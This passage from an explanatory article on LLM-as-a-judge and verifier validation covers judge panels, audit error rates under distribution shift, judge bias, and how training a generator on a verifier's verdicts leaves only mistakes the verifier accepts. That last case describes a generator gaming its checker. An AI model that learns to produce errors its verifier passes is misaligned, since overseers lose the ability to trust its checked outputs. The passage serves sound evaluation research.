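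Adding judges and requiring them all to agree also means accepting fewer wrong outputs but rejecting more correct ones. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed every possible panel from six open models and had the panels review 492 database queries. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, because each added judge could veto a query.

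### When the guarantee lapses

An audit measures the error rate for the mix of answers it sampled. Suppose 90% of accepted answers concern ordinary loans and are wrong 3% of the time, while 10% concern unusual loans and are wrong 23% of the time. The overall error rate is 5%. If unusual loans grow to half of the accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 13%, even though the generator and the verifier haven't changed. A developer who recorded the type of loan in the audit can recalculate the rate for the new mix, but needs new labels for any type the audit didn't include. The conformal guarantee also fails when the mix changes, because the new answers are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones.

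A new generator also changes the verifier's error rates, as Zhou and colleagues found. In Ullah and Serwadda's experiments, the best single judge's true acceptance rate exceeded its false acceptance rate by just under 40 percentage points over all queries, but by more than 80 on queries written by CodeLlama 34B. They recommend validating a panel of judges on the generator a team uses. Validation takes more labels when the generator is strong, because the false acceptance rate can only be measured on wrong answers. If 2% of a generator's answers are wrong, a developer has to label about 5,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

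Correcting for a judge's bias is no safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparisons between models as more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a correction may not fit both models equally well. Dorner and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, where every graded model is right on every yes/no question the judge gets right, ranking the models by their agreement with the judge exactly reverses the true order. Each extra question a better model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so the better model agrees with the judge less often.

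Training the generator on the verifier's decisions does the most damage. Take the ordinary verifier in the table above, which accepted 360 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. Suppose the developer trains the generator on these 420 answers until it produces the same mix, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same kind of answer. The generator is now right 86% of the time, but all its mistakes are of kinds the verifier accepts, so the false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 100%. A developer who combined the new accuracy with the old error rates would expect 98% of accepted answers to be correct, but the true figure is still 86%.

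In real training, a generator also learns from the correct answers, so it may stop making some mistakes that the verifier would have accepted. The old labels can't show how many of these mistakes have disappeared, because they describe answers the generator gave before it was retrained. The developer therefore has to label a fresh sample after each round of training.

Selective Strong Verification handles change better because it keeps collecting labels and adjusting its thresholds. But its guarantee covers the average error rate since the start. If the system accepted 3% of the first 10,000 wrong answers and 45% of the next 500, the average would be 5%, so the developer has to track the error rate on recent answers separately.
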